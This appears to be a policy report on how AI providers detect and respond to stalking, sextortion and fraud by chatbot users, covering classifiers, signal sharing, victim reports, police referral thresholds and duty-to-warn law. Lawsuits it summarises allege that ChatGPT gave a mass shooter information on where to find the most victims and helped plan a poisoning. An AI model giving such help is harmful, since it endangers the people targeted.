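The classifier has two stages, both using the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout. The first reads a message and the 50 before it, decides whether the message is harassment, and gives a reason. The second stage runs only if the first finds harassment. It reads the conversation and the first stage's reasoning, with instructions to be more conservative, and makes the final decision. The table compares the classifier with the researchers' two baseline systems.

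| System | Harassing messages caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 7,485 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage language model | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| Combination of 30 classifiers trained on social media data | 16 | 82 | 16% |
| Toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier | 13 | 135 | 9% |

The language model caught the most harassment, but more than four in five of its flags were wrong. Its accuracy was 98%, which is lower than the 99.5% a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

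The second stage cut false alarms from 156 to 109, whereas a check that removed 99% of them would have left one or two. Both stages used the same model, which probably explains part of the difference, and the second stage could also read the first's argument for flagging the message. Lu and colleagues suspect that the second stage also discarded some real harassment, especially when the abuse was indirect or its target was only implied.

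With 40 real cases, the true recall could plausibly be between about 45% and 74%, and the range would be wider if many of the cases came from the same few conversations. The researchers also refined their instructions dozens of times using results on the same messages, so performance on new messages would probably be worse. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of context, because the three systems differ in much more than how many messages they read.

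The researchers also had a model draft replies for the teenagers. In 100 cases, three evaluators compared these with what the teenagers had written, without knowing which was which. They found the AI's replies more helpful in about 80%, though less natural. At least 59 of the 100 cases must have come from the classifier's own flags, many of which were probably false alarms. Nobody sent the AI's replies, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped any harassment.

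Very little of this carries over directly to chatbot logs. On Instagram, the offender insults the victim in the text that the classifier reads. A man using a chatbot is usually polite to it, and the abuse happens later and somewhere else. The Instagram classifier can also read the victim's replies, whereas Laura appears in the chatbot's logs only through what the man enters. The most useful evidence would be her message asking him to stop, but unless he pastes it in, the provider may never learn that the contact is unwanted.

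The base rate is also very different. About 0.5% of the Instagram messages were harassing, and they came from a group that included teenagers chosen partly because they had been bullied. At 1 case in 100,000, the same error rates would produce about 2,400 false alarms for each real case the classifier caught.

Classifiers trained on whole conversations may do better. Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* (2025) reports that a Korean-language classifier for grooming, trained on 50,000 conversations, has entered testing with "promising early results". However, those conversations also contain both sides, because groomers talk to their victims.

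### What companies share

When the evidence is split between services, companies can find the pattern only by sharing information. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, launched a programme called Lantern for this purpose in 2023. A member that finds such abuse reviews it manually and uploads a "signal", such as a web address, an image hash, a keyword or account details, tagged with the kind of abuse. Other members compare the signal with their records, investigate, and act only if they find a violation of their own rules.

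According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, companies shared 983,602 signals that year. About 96% were web addresses or hashes, and only 6,941 were account details. But of the 1,215 signals for sextortion, 1,173 were account details and nine were hashes. That makes sense, because an image made for one victim is unlikely to turn up on another service, while the blackmailer's email address might.

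In one case, signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a man's Facebook account. He appeared to be coercing several boys into making sexual images and threatening to expose them if they refused to send more. He seems to have been the head coach at a children's football academy in Britain. Police arrested him, and he was on bail when the report came out.

Three of Lantern's 31 members are financial institutions. They told the Tech Coalition that the signals let them detect sextortion payments they would otherwise have missed. A bank can use such a signal to check whether the recipient of a payment is someone Instagram has already linked to blackmail.

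Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern (31,485 elsewhere in the same report). The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gave a figure of 102,082 for 2024. The number fell even though new signals more than tripled in 2025. Each signal may have become less useful on average, and the Tech Coalition acknowledges a decline in signals containing account details. But companies report results voluntarily and keep changing how they count them, which could also explain part of the fall.

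Lantern does little for an adult such as Laura, because members may share only signals about child sexual exploitation. The results so far also include little from AI companies. Social media companies supplied all 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, most of them links to nudification tools.

Exchanges for scam signals cover adults. The largest figures come from the Global Signal Exchange, a British non-profit co-founded by Google, which had 1.2 billion signals in June 2026, according to PPC Land. Many of its signals concern web domains. If a bank flags a fraudulent domain, an advertising company can refuse to run ads for it.

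Sharing data between companies can expose many scam accounts when criminals reuse their infrastructure. Meta (2024) reports that two British banks shared 185 web addresses with it in a six-month pilot, which led it to remove about 20,000 scammers' accounts, or about 108 per address. A person running one fake romance may have no website and only one account, so the companies would have almost nothing to match.

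OpenAI signed an industry accord on scams in March 2026, alongside Google, Meta and others, according to *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026). The signatories plan to share threat intelligence, but it is unclear whether that will include leads about a fraudster with a single victim.

### How a mistake spreads

If one company wrongly bans an innocent man, he loses one account. If it also shares his details, he may lose several. Suppose he has accounts with six other members, and each has a 10% chance of accepting the mistaken signal. The probability that at least one of them also bans him is

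$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023), which the Tech Coalition commissioned before the launch, warned of this cumulative effect. It found that most participants checked signals manually, but that some might act on them automatically. Laws that require companies to remove abuse material could push them toward automatic action, since ignoring a signal might look like negligence. Participants also told BSR that signals often lacked the context needed to verify them. That makes the promised independent review much less independent, because a reviewer with only an email address and the tag "sextortion" may have to trust the company that sent the signal.

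Agreement between companies can also be misleading. In one Lantern case, signals from Meta matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, which strengthened confidence in the earlier bans. That added confidence is reasonable if the companies reached their conclusions separately. But if Discord had banned someone because of a signal from Meta, and Meta then treated the ban as confirmation, Meta would be counting the same evidence twice. Companies should therefore record where the suspicion behind each signal began.

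Lantern has some protections. It doesn't automate bans, and companies send signals about children who abuse other children only to the company concerned. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, but the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each, so it's unclear how many were mistakes and how many had reached the end of their retention period. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so a member that discovers an error has to persuade that company to correct it. BSR adds that the person affected may get no explanation or workable appeal.

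In June 2026, the Global Signal Exchange introduced a tool that lets members report in bulk whether signals were correct. It is also testing a system that sends signals to members as soon as they arrive, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Speed helps against fraud because money moves quickly, but corrections to wrong signals need to reach members just as fast.

### Files on people who never signed up

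To notice that Laura keeps coming up, a provider has to keep a record of her, even though she may never have used the chatbot. The record would include the studio she goes to and the fact that a man is fixated on her, and she could not see or correct it. An employee might misuse it, or a thief might steal it. A provider that tracked every named person would also build files on millions of colleagues, children and patients whom users mention for ordinary reasons.

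This is a decisive objection to an index in which staff can type a name and read what every user has written about that person, because an employee could use it to stalk someone. The objection is weaker against reviewing one account at a time, because the provider usually has the conversations about Laura already. A summary makes them easier to find and read, which does reduce her privacy, though less than collecting new information about her would.

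A provider could keep the useful part of the pattern without storing her name in the summary. When a conversation mentions her, a program could use a secret key tied to the user's account to turn her name into a code. "Laura Beck" would produce the same code every time this man mentioned her and a different one in anyone else's account. The summary would then show that Person 7F had come up in six conversations and had asked the user to stop. A reviewer would learn her name only by opening the cited conversations.

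The code would fail if he called her "Laura" one week and "my ex" the next, unless a model first worked out that he meant the same woman. Anyone with the key could also test guesses at the name, so the company would have to store the key separately and delete it along with the summary.

Time limits also help. BSR recommended them for personal data in Lantern, along with technical barriers to downloading signals in bulk. A 30-day limit would cover all six requests in the example, but a man who made one every two months would go undetected. The provider could also wait for a worrying signal, such as a mention that someone has asked for no more contact, before summarising the earlier conversations. It would then have no file on most people whom users mention, but it would miss a stalker who never reveals such a detail. When it shares a signal with another company, it can send the offender's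 account details and leave out Laura's details.

Providers could measure how much these protections reduce detection by rerunning confirmed cases with full names, with codes and with no names, then counting how many the system still detects. I suspect that using codes would reduce detection only slightly when the offender uses one account.

They lose much more if he opens a second account, because her code changes. Matching her name across accounts would solve that but would recreate the index that makes the objection so strong. One compromise is to search for a name only when the person named asks. The provider would have to confirm her identity first, or her stalker could pose as her to learn what other people had written about her.

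## What happens after a flag or a victim's report

A provider can search for Laura's name at her request only if she has a way to ask. She may well learn of the harm before any detector flags it. When the hostile message arrives, or her manager asks about a complaint from a colleague who doesn't exist, she knows, unlike the provider, that she told the man to stop and that the complaint is false.

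Victims' reports could therefore be much better evidence than automated flags. In the earlier example, fewer than 1% of the people the detector flagged were offenders. Even if 19 out of 20 reports were mistaken or malicious, a reported user would be about five times as likely as a flagged one to be an offender.

### What a usable report needs

Laura may never have used the chatbot, so the reporting form has to work for people without an account. It also has to accept a complaint about a person without requiring a link to the offending content, because some victims have only a text message and a strong suspicion.

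OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies reporting child exploitation to the authorities state who, what, where and when. The same details suit an adult victim's report to a company, although she can supply only some of them.

| | What Laura can supply | What the provider has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The man's name, email address and phone numbers, and proof of her own identity | His account, and any others he uses |
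| What | The full text of the message and the false complaint | The conversations that produced them |
| Where | Her country, and the services he used to contact her | Which police force could act |
| When | The date of each contact, and the date she told him to stop | Which of his requests came after that date |

An email address may lead the provider to an account, but it doesn't show that the man used the account against her. The material itself is better evidence. If a distinctive 20-word sentence from the complaint also appears in his chat history, coincidence is very unlikely. If he rewrote the text before sending it, a search for similar meaning might still find the original, though the match would be less certain. Both searches require the provider to still have the conversations, so it should preserve the account's records as soon as a serious report arrives, before it decides whether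 she is right.

Proving identity should be no harder than necessary. A woman whose stalker collects facts about her has good reason not to send a copy of her passport to a company she has never dealt with. She could instead show that she controls the phone number or email address that received the messages. A lawyer or a domestic abuse charity could also file the report for her.

After a victim reports, she needs the company to review her report by a set deadline and tell her the outcome. A threat to kill her should reach a reviewer within hours, while a month-old insult can wait a few days. Jane Doe got a reply from OpenAI the day after her report but says she never learned the outcome. If so, she couldn't have known whether to expect more reports about her. The company should tell a victim whether it found the text she submitted and acted against the account that produced it. That reveals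 little about the user that she didn't already know, and the company can keep the rest of his conversations private.

### Reports from abusers

An abusive man can also file a victim's report. Suppose his ex-wife used a chatbot to draft an angry message to him. He could report her for harassment, attach the real message, and perhaps get her account closed while she is preparing for a custody hearing. He could also pose as her to find out what she has been telling the chatbot about him.

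OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* warns that submitting "manifestly unfounded notices" may lead to action against the sender. That rule could stop someone from filing 50 absurd complaints but not from telling one plausible lie. A company that applied it too eagerly would also punish real victims who have little evidence.

A better protection is to let a report trigger a review of the account but never justify a penalty by itself. Under the earlier assumptions, a 5% chance of guilt easily justifies human review but falls far short of the 29% needed for a serious penalty. The reviewer can then check the account's history, which the person reporting usually can't forge. However, if a couple shares a laptop, the man could type incriminating requests into the woman's account and then report her. Login times and device records might reveal this, but not reliably when both use the same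 machine.

Keeping the victim's name confidential helps less here than in most complaint systems, because a man who has sent a message to only one woman will guess who reported it. The provider should therefore ask her, before it acts, whether closing his account would put her in danger.

### Where a victim can go now

OpenAI invites appeals and complaints through a safety email address or its support pages. Anthropic also takes safety reports by email, and Google has a web form for legal complaints about content. These channels differ more in what happens after a report than in who may submit one. American law sets a 48-hour deadline for removing an intimate image, but none of these channels comes with a legal deadline for investigating an adult stalker's private chatbot account.

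Victims can use a single service to try to block an image across several companies. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, serves adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down (which is older than the American law of the same name) serves people whose image dates from before they turned 18. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer, which calculates a hash. Only the hash leaves the device, so the victim doesn't have to show the image to a stranger. Participating companies then compare the hash with what their users upload.

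However, the victim needs a copy of the image to hash it, so she can't do this if a blackmailer claims to have made pictures of her but sends none. If he sends one, she can block that version, but hash matching misses new fakes and anything he sends through an end-to-end encrypted app.

A regulator can help someone whom a company ignores. Australia's eSafety Commissioner takes complaints from individuals about intimate images, serious online abuse of adults and cyberbullying of children, and can order a service to remove material. Adults generally have to complain to the service first, unless the complaint is about an intimate image. Britain's Ofcom supervises companies' systems and doesn't settle individual complaints. But even in Australia, a removal order is poorly suited to Laura's problem. It could take down a false accusation posted about her, but the chatbot conversation that produced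 the accusation isn't public, so there is nothing to take down.

### From a refusal to the police

Once a reviewer believes a report or an automated flag, the provider can respond in roughly six ways, ranging from mild to severe, though a notice to the target can be more dangerous than a referral if it reaches the wrong person.

| Response | What it can achieve | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds one piece of help at once | People with an innocent reason for asking, usually slightly |
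| Warning | Gives a wavering user a reason to stop | A distressed user who feels accused |
| Restriction | Slows repeated attempts and gives staff time to review | A user who needs the feature for work |
| Ban | Ends the use of one account | An innocent user who loses work and records; a victim whom the offender blames |
| Notice to the target | Lets her take precautions and supply evidence | The target, if it is a false alarm or the offender reads her messages |
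| Referral | Brings in people who can visit, search and arrest | An innocent user, and anyone at home when police arrive |

Warnings might work better against one-to-one harm than against organised crime, because a man rewriting his fourth message to a former girlfriend might be embarrassed by one, while a scam ring won't be. The chatbot could tell him that she has asked him to stop, that more messages may be a crime, and that there are helplines for people worried about their own behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced similar interventions for a different crime in November 2026, intended to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. To test whether this works on stalkers, a provider could show the warning to a random half of the users whose requests would trigger it, excluding anyone who seems immediately dangerous, and compare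 how many in each half return with another request about the same person.

OpenAI has recently added restrictions between a refusal and a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause is easy to undo, so the company can impose one on weaker evidence than a ban would need. But the man who asked about Laura's pottery studio never mentioned violence, so he probably wouldn't trigger a pause.

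A banned user can open another account or go to another company. The ban can also stop the provider from seeing what he does just as he becomes angrier, so there is good reason to keep the evidence and to decide about a referral at the same time as the ban.

OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress, and in April 2026 it promised a feature that lets an adult choose a trusted contact. Vidhya Ramalingam of Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, argues in a statement published by OpenAI that parents need a way to get more context along with the notification. OpenAI's April rules name the police, parents and the user's own contact, but don't mention telling the person a user is threatening.

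A provider has reasons to hesitate before warning the target. It may know only that a user hates someone called Laura Beck, and there could be hundreds of people with that name. Even if an email reaches the right Laura, her husband could see it if he checks her phone. And if the user was writing a revenge fantasy he would never act on, the provider has frightened her for nothing and exposed him. Police or a domestic abuse service could deliver the warning more safely than an automated email, so notifying the target is hard to separate from referring the case to them.

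### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented decision not to refer a case to the police involved a mass killing rather than harm aimed at one person. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case led OpenAI to explain publicly what its threshold for calling the police had been.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account that June but made no referral, because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

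The detector therefore worked, and so did the first part of the review. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* says about a dozen employees looked at the posts. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff were alarmed enough to consider alerting the police. Better detection of that first account would have changed nothing unless OpenAI had also decided differently about what it found.

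Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police might have visited, found no crime and left, as happens with many warnings that seem significant only in hindsight. But according to the letter, OpenAI would refer the same account today, so the company regards the old threshold as too high.

When a company lowers its threshold for referrals, it could apply the new one to everyone it banned for violence in the previous year, which would probably take little work. According to the letter, OpenAI began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention a review of past bans. If the new criteria were ready early enough, such a review might have brought this account back to a reviewer's attention before the shooting.

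### When OpenAI calls the police now

Under rules OpenAI published in April 2026, staff investigating the most serious flagged cases assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It no longer requires a user to have stated the target, means and timing of an attack before it can reach that conclusion.

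This change should help with stalkers. A man obsessed with one woman names her constantly but may never give a date or mention a weapon. If a checklist required a target, a date and a weapon, he could write about her every day for months without meeting it.

The word "imminent" still excludes many serious harms. A carer may drain an old man's savings over two years, or a man may send a woman's employer a new false accusation every month, but neither is about to injure anyone. A provider could refer such cases less urgently, to a fraud unit or through the victim, but the published rules don't describe any such route for adults.

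The case of Darren Zhou, who used ChatGPT to plan his ex-girlfriend's murder, shows how a referral can help a single victim. He began telling it about their break-up in March 2026 and later mentioned her schedule and weapons he claimed to have bought. OpenAI alerted the FBI in May. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, says police went to check that the woman was safe. She had kept screenshots of harassing messages from unfamiliar numbers. Detectives compared them with the chat records and found details unique to Zhou, according to Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*.

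Her screenshots didn't prove who had sent the messages, and his chats could have been a fantasy, but together they supported charges of aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. Under the plea deal, he must wear a GPS ankle monitor for two years, attend a programme for abusers and have no contact with her.

The chat records that reached the sheriff's office contained only Zhou's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo reports that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer has made the same complaint about the evidence against his client. Without the replies, police could badly misread a message such as "I'll do it on Friday", which might have followed a proposal from the chatbot to write a thriller together. OpenAI advises including enough of the chat in child exploitation reports to establish what it means, and there seems to be no good reason to give police less in a case that could put someone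 in prison.

OpenAI says its roughly 200 referrals in the third quarter are disrupting violent plots. It linked to two news stories in support, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and both involve particular victims. Two examples can't show how often a referral prevents violence. To find out, OpenAI would have to ask the police what, if anything, they found in each case.

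### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's stated policy allows it to disclose user information in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death, if prompt disclosure may avert it. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes this policy in covering one of several recent referrals.

In August 2026 a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote this on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). He said he had been joking, and police had not charged him by early September. Later that month a Florida woman wrote that she had a new gun and would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin,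 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She said she used Claude as a diary. She faces a felony charge with a maximum sentence of 15 years.

In another case, Anthropic gave a user's messages to the FBI after he threatened its headquarters. South Korean police then visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

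In all three cases the target was Anthropic, its chief executive or a police agency, all targets with guards and lawyers. These may just be the cases journalists hear about, since a sheriff has an obvious reason to publicise a threat to his own office. If Anthropic also refers threats against ex-wives, it could easily publish the number without identifying anyone.

Brinsa complains that Anthropic hasn't published who makes these decisions, how quickly, or against what threshold. The delay from Friday to Tuesday shows why those details matter, since four days is a long time in an emergency, and if the threat wasn't an emergency, it's unclear why the emergency policy applied.

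### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

The steps described so far are mostly voluntary in the United States. The main legal argument for making them compulsory comes from a 1969 murder. Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, who was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

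After Tarasoff's parents sued, California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist who recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that can mean warning the victim or telling the police. In Tarasoff's case, someone had told the police, but that did not protect her.

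Ordinarily, nobody has a legal duty to protect a stranger from a third person. The court made an exception because the therapist had a special relationship with the patient and could foresee the danger. The argument for applying this reasoning to AI is that a chatbot provider may likewise be the only party besides the user who knows about a plan to harm someone, and the intended victim can't protect herself if she doesn't know about it.

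The comparison between an AI company and a therapist is weakest in how well each knows the person involved. A therapist meets the patient, makes a professional judgement and is responsible for only a few dozen people. A company with a billion users hasn't met any of them, and the score its classifier gives a user isn't a diagnosis. A duty based on what the company *should* have noticed could push it to read everyone's conversations.

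The comparison is much stronger once a trained employee has read an account and found a serious threat to a named woman, or the woman has reported the threat herself. The company then has actual knowledge. A duty that began only then wouldn't require companies to search for threats, but it would give them a reason not to look. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by also requiring a working channel for victims' reports, so that a company couldn't avoid knowledge just by not reviewing accounts.

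Tarasoff also applies most easily to a threat against one named woman, unlike AI laws that require a minimum number of casualties. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable person to warn. For the same reason, a vague plan to attack a crowd is among the hardest cases for the doctrine.

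### What American privacy law permits

The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies may disclose about their customers' communications, but it makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may give the authorities the relevant messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that disclosure can't wait. As Van Dort explains, no American law *requires* a provider to report a credible threat.

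The exception covers disclosure only to government bodies, which complicates a duty to warn the victim. A company that forwarded a man's messages to the woman he was threatening might violate the Act, even though the Act would let it send the same messages to the police. A short warning that didn't quote the messages would be safer, and the company might also argue that users consented to disclosure in its terms of service. Courts could still disagree about whether, and how far, the Act applies to chatbots.

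This exception helps victims of financial crime less than victims of violence, because losing one's savings doesn't involve a danger of death or serious injury. Extortion of a suicidal teenager might qualify if the provider knew he was suicidal.

Van Dort proposes a reporting duty modelled on the one for child sexual abuse material. Providers would send serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. Providers would have to report threats they knew about but not search for them. This would take the hardest decisions away from companies with a commercial interest in them. The danger is that the tipline would get too many reports, because a company that faces large fines for staying silent and none for reporting too much will forward anything doubtful. A tipline that received 20,000 weak reports a week would need to rank them using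 the same kind of software that produced them.

The European Union already imposes a narrower duty. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, even if there is only one potential victim. How this duty applies to AI depends on which parts of a chatbot count as hosting.

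### The lawsuits

Several cases now in American courts could settle whether a provider owes anything to the people its users hurt. Bloomberg Government groups Doe's suit with other cases about whether ChatGPT inflames real-world violence, and mentions another suit over a murder-suicide.

The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in May 2026, after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has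 answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

"We could not have known" may be a good defence if no one at the company had read the conversations. It is harder to use against someone like Doe, who says she told OpenAI who her stalker was and what he was doing. Even if OpenAI wins the Florida case, victims who gave notice might still have a reasonable case, provided the court relies on what OpenAI knew and doesn't reject a duty to warn altogether.

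In November 2026 James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him. He survived an alleged poisoning in 2025. Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) reports that the suit lists nine causes of action. No court has yet tested the allegations.

If the allegations are true, this is one-to-one harm in its most serious form, and a hard case for a duty to warn. Crime writers, nurses and parents whose toddler has swallowed something also ask about poisons. The provider has someone to warn if a user names her husband and says she wants him dead, but not if she asks only about doses and symptoms. The outcome should depend heavily on what the conversations contained and whether anyone at OpenAI saw them.

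### How early to refer

If OpenAI refers people to the police earlier, the police will visit more innocent people. Suppose a company makes 200 referrals a quarter, and half of them involve a real danger. If it lowers its threshold and adds 800 weaker cases, of which 10% are real, referrals involving a real danger rise from 100 to 180 a quarter, while those involving none rise from 100 to 820.

| | Referrals | Real dangers | Innocent people referred |
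|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Added by the lower threshold | 800 | 80 | 720 |

The new policy finds 80 more dangerous people but also adds 720 mistakes, or nine for each extra person found. The overall precision of 18% makes this look better than it is, because that average includes the 100 easy cases. A company deciding whether to lower its threshold should look only at the added cases.

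Whether nine mistakes are too many depends on what the police do. A phone call from a patient officer is unpleasant, but armed officers at the door of a frightened man who owns a gun could get someone killed. Van Dort acknowledges that expert screening cannot remove that risk. A mistake could also lead to a long detention, like the farmer's 54 days in custody.

When a user has threatened a particular person, police can start by talking to her, which they can't do when the threat is against a crowd. In Zhou's case they checked on the woman, and her screenshots supplied evidence that OpenAI could never have had. If the person threatened says she changed her phone number because of the user, the case becomes much stronger. If she says that they parted as friends and he writes crime novels, police may not need to visit him. Her account is a second check based on independent information, which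 another classifier reading the same chat can't provide. That would justify referring these cases to police on weaker evidence than cases in which they have to begin with an arrest. Police need to take care when the two still live together, since he may notice an officer at the door before she can explain.

Earlier referral may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. A man frightened by his own might tell a chatbot before he tells anyone else, and a good answer could calm him and lead him to see a doctor. But if he has read about the Florida woman and her diary, he may keep quiet or use a model that nobody monitors.

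There is some evidence that this kind of silence can be deadly. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced therapists' duties to warn at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden their threats, or therapists may have avoided violent patients. Comparing states can't show which happened, or rule out every other cause. Chatbots also differ from therapists, and many users presumably don't know that a company might read what they type.

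Providers could test for this effect by checking, after a widely reported arrest, whether fewer users in that region admit to violent thoughts and whether fewer follow a link to a crisis line. A lasting fall in both would be a serious argument against a lower threshold, and a reason to tell users plainly, before they confide in a chatbot, that a fantasy or a fit of anger alone will not lead to a police visit. A company can promise that only if its reviewers apply the rule consistently.

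## Encrypted messages, private use and models nobody monitors

A man who keeps his violent thoughts from ChatGPT because he fears a police visit can type them into a model on his own laptop, where no company will read them. He could also use an AI service that keeps no records, or send his threats through an encrypted app. The first two choices hide his conversations with the model from AI companies, and the third hides his threats from the messaging company.

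### What each choice hides

End-to-end encryption hides messages from the service carrying them, but an AI provider can still read an ordinary chatbot conversation because its model needs the unencrypted text to answer. If a blackmailer drafts a threat in ChatGPT and sends it over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, OpenAI can read the draft even though Signal can't read the message.

An AI service that keeps no logs can still run a classifier on a request as it arrives and refuse it. But it cannot later compare six requests about the same woman, check whether a false complaint came from a particular account, or give police the conversation.

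An offender who runs an open-weight model on his own machine avoids even that first check. He still has to get the result to somebody, though, and his computer may keep copies of what he made.

| What the offender uses | What becomes invisible, and to whom | Who can still see something |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encrypted app | The content of delivery and pressure, to the messaging company | The victim, who reads every message; the AI provider, if he drafted them there; a bank, if money moves |
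| AI service without logs | Gathering facts and making material, to anyone who looks later | The service's own classifier at the moment of the request; the victim |
| Open-weight model at home | Gathering facts and making material, to every AI provider | The messaging company, if it can read the message; police who search the computer; the victim |

An offender who runs a model on their own computer and sends threats through an encrypted app leaves very little for any company to find. The victim still receives the threat, which is another reason to make reporting easy.

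### Services that barely check

A company can also keep full records but hardly look at them. In the companion-app findings mentioned earlier, eSafety reports that Chub AI and Nomi did not check inputs and outputs across all the models they used between July and September 2025. Chai did not check outputs across all of its models. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety or moderation staff.

The regulator asked about children, so its findings don't show how these companies would handle an adult stalker. But a company without moderators would presumably struggle with even a report as detailed as Jane Doe's.

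The four companies also said how many reports of child sexual exploitation they had received and confirmed that quarter. Character.AI had 1,527 and Nomi had two. That is about 760 times as many reports, but Character.AI had only about 17 times as many users among Australian children. The comparison is rough because the reports are worldwide and the user figures cover only Australia. Still, a company with nobody to review reports will confirm few of them, whatever its users are doing.

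After receiving the notices, Nomi told the regulator about improvements to its detection of abuse material. Chub AI blocked Australian users instead. Geo-blocking usually relies on a user's internet address, so Australians could probably still reach the service by disguising their location.

### What falling reports can show

Many sextortion offenders now move to private or encrypted apps more quickly. NCMEC adds that some encrypted platforms may send it few or no reports, but doesn't say how many offenders move.

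The total number of reports that NCMEC receives doesn't show how much encryption alone reduces reporting. *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender* (Coffren, 2025) gives totals of 36.2 million for 2023 and 20.5 million for 2024. About 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop came from a change in counting that lets companies bundle many reports of the same viral image into one. NCMEC attributes the other 7 million to encryption and to a handful of platforms that reported less, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

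Other counts rose sharply in the same period. Reports of online enticement, in which an adult communicates with a child to commit a sexual offence, almost tripled in 2024 to more than 546,000. Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. Coffren attributes these increases largely or wholly to a law passed in May 2024 that required companies to report both crimes. The counts don't establish that trafficking grew tenfold in a year or that abuse fell by 7 million cases.

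This counter-argument is correct, but it doesn't refute NCMEC's complaint that encryption "blinds companies" to abuse, which could be true whether abuse is rising, falling or staying the same. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that companies detect less when they can't read messages. They don't measure how much of the undetected abuse was one-to-one harm. Some of the lost reports probably concerned known images rather than new fakes made for blackmail.

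There is even less evidence about AI tools. In the first half of 2025, members of the public sent NCMEC 75 reports of financial sextortion involving generative AI. NCMEC received 23,593 reports of financial sextortion in total, but comparing the two figures would give a misleading estimate of AI's share, because most of the total came from companies and many victims can't tell how an offender made an image. The 75 reports also don't show whether the offender used a monitored service, an unmonitored website or a model run at home.

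Evidence about nudification suggests that many people use whatever tools are easiest to reach. James Strahler had more than 100 web-based models on his phone. AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026) reports that American senators pressed Apple in November 2026 over nudification apps that teenagers could get. Apple can remove apps from its store, but nobody can remove a model from a stranger's hard drive or easily count the people who run one there, so the visible cases probably make local models look rarer than they are.

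### Europe's argument about scanning messages

The European Union has spent years arguing over whether companies may scan private messages. Its ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail. Some providers were already scanning for child abuse material, so in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption to let them continue, and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

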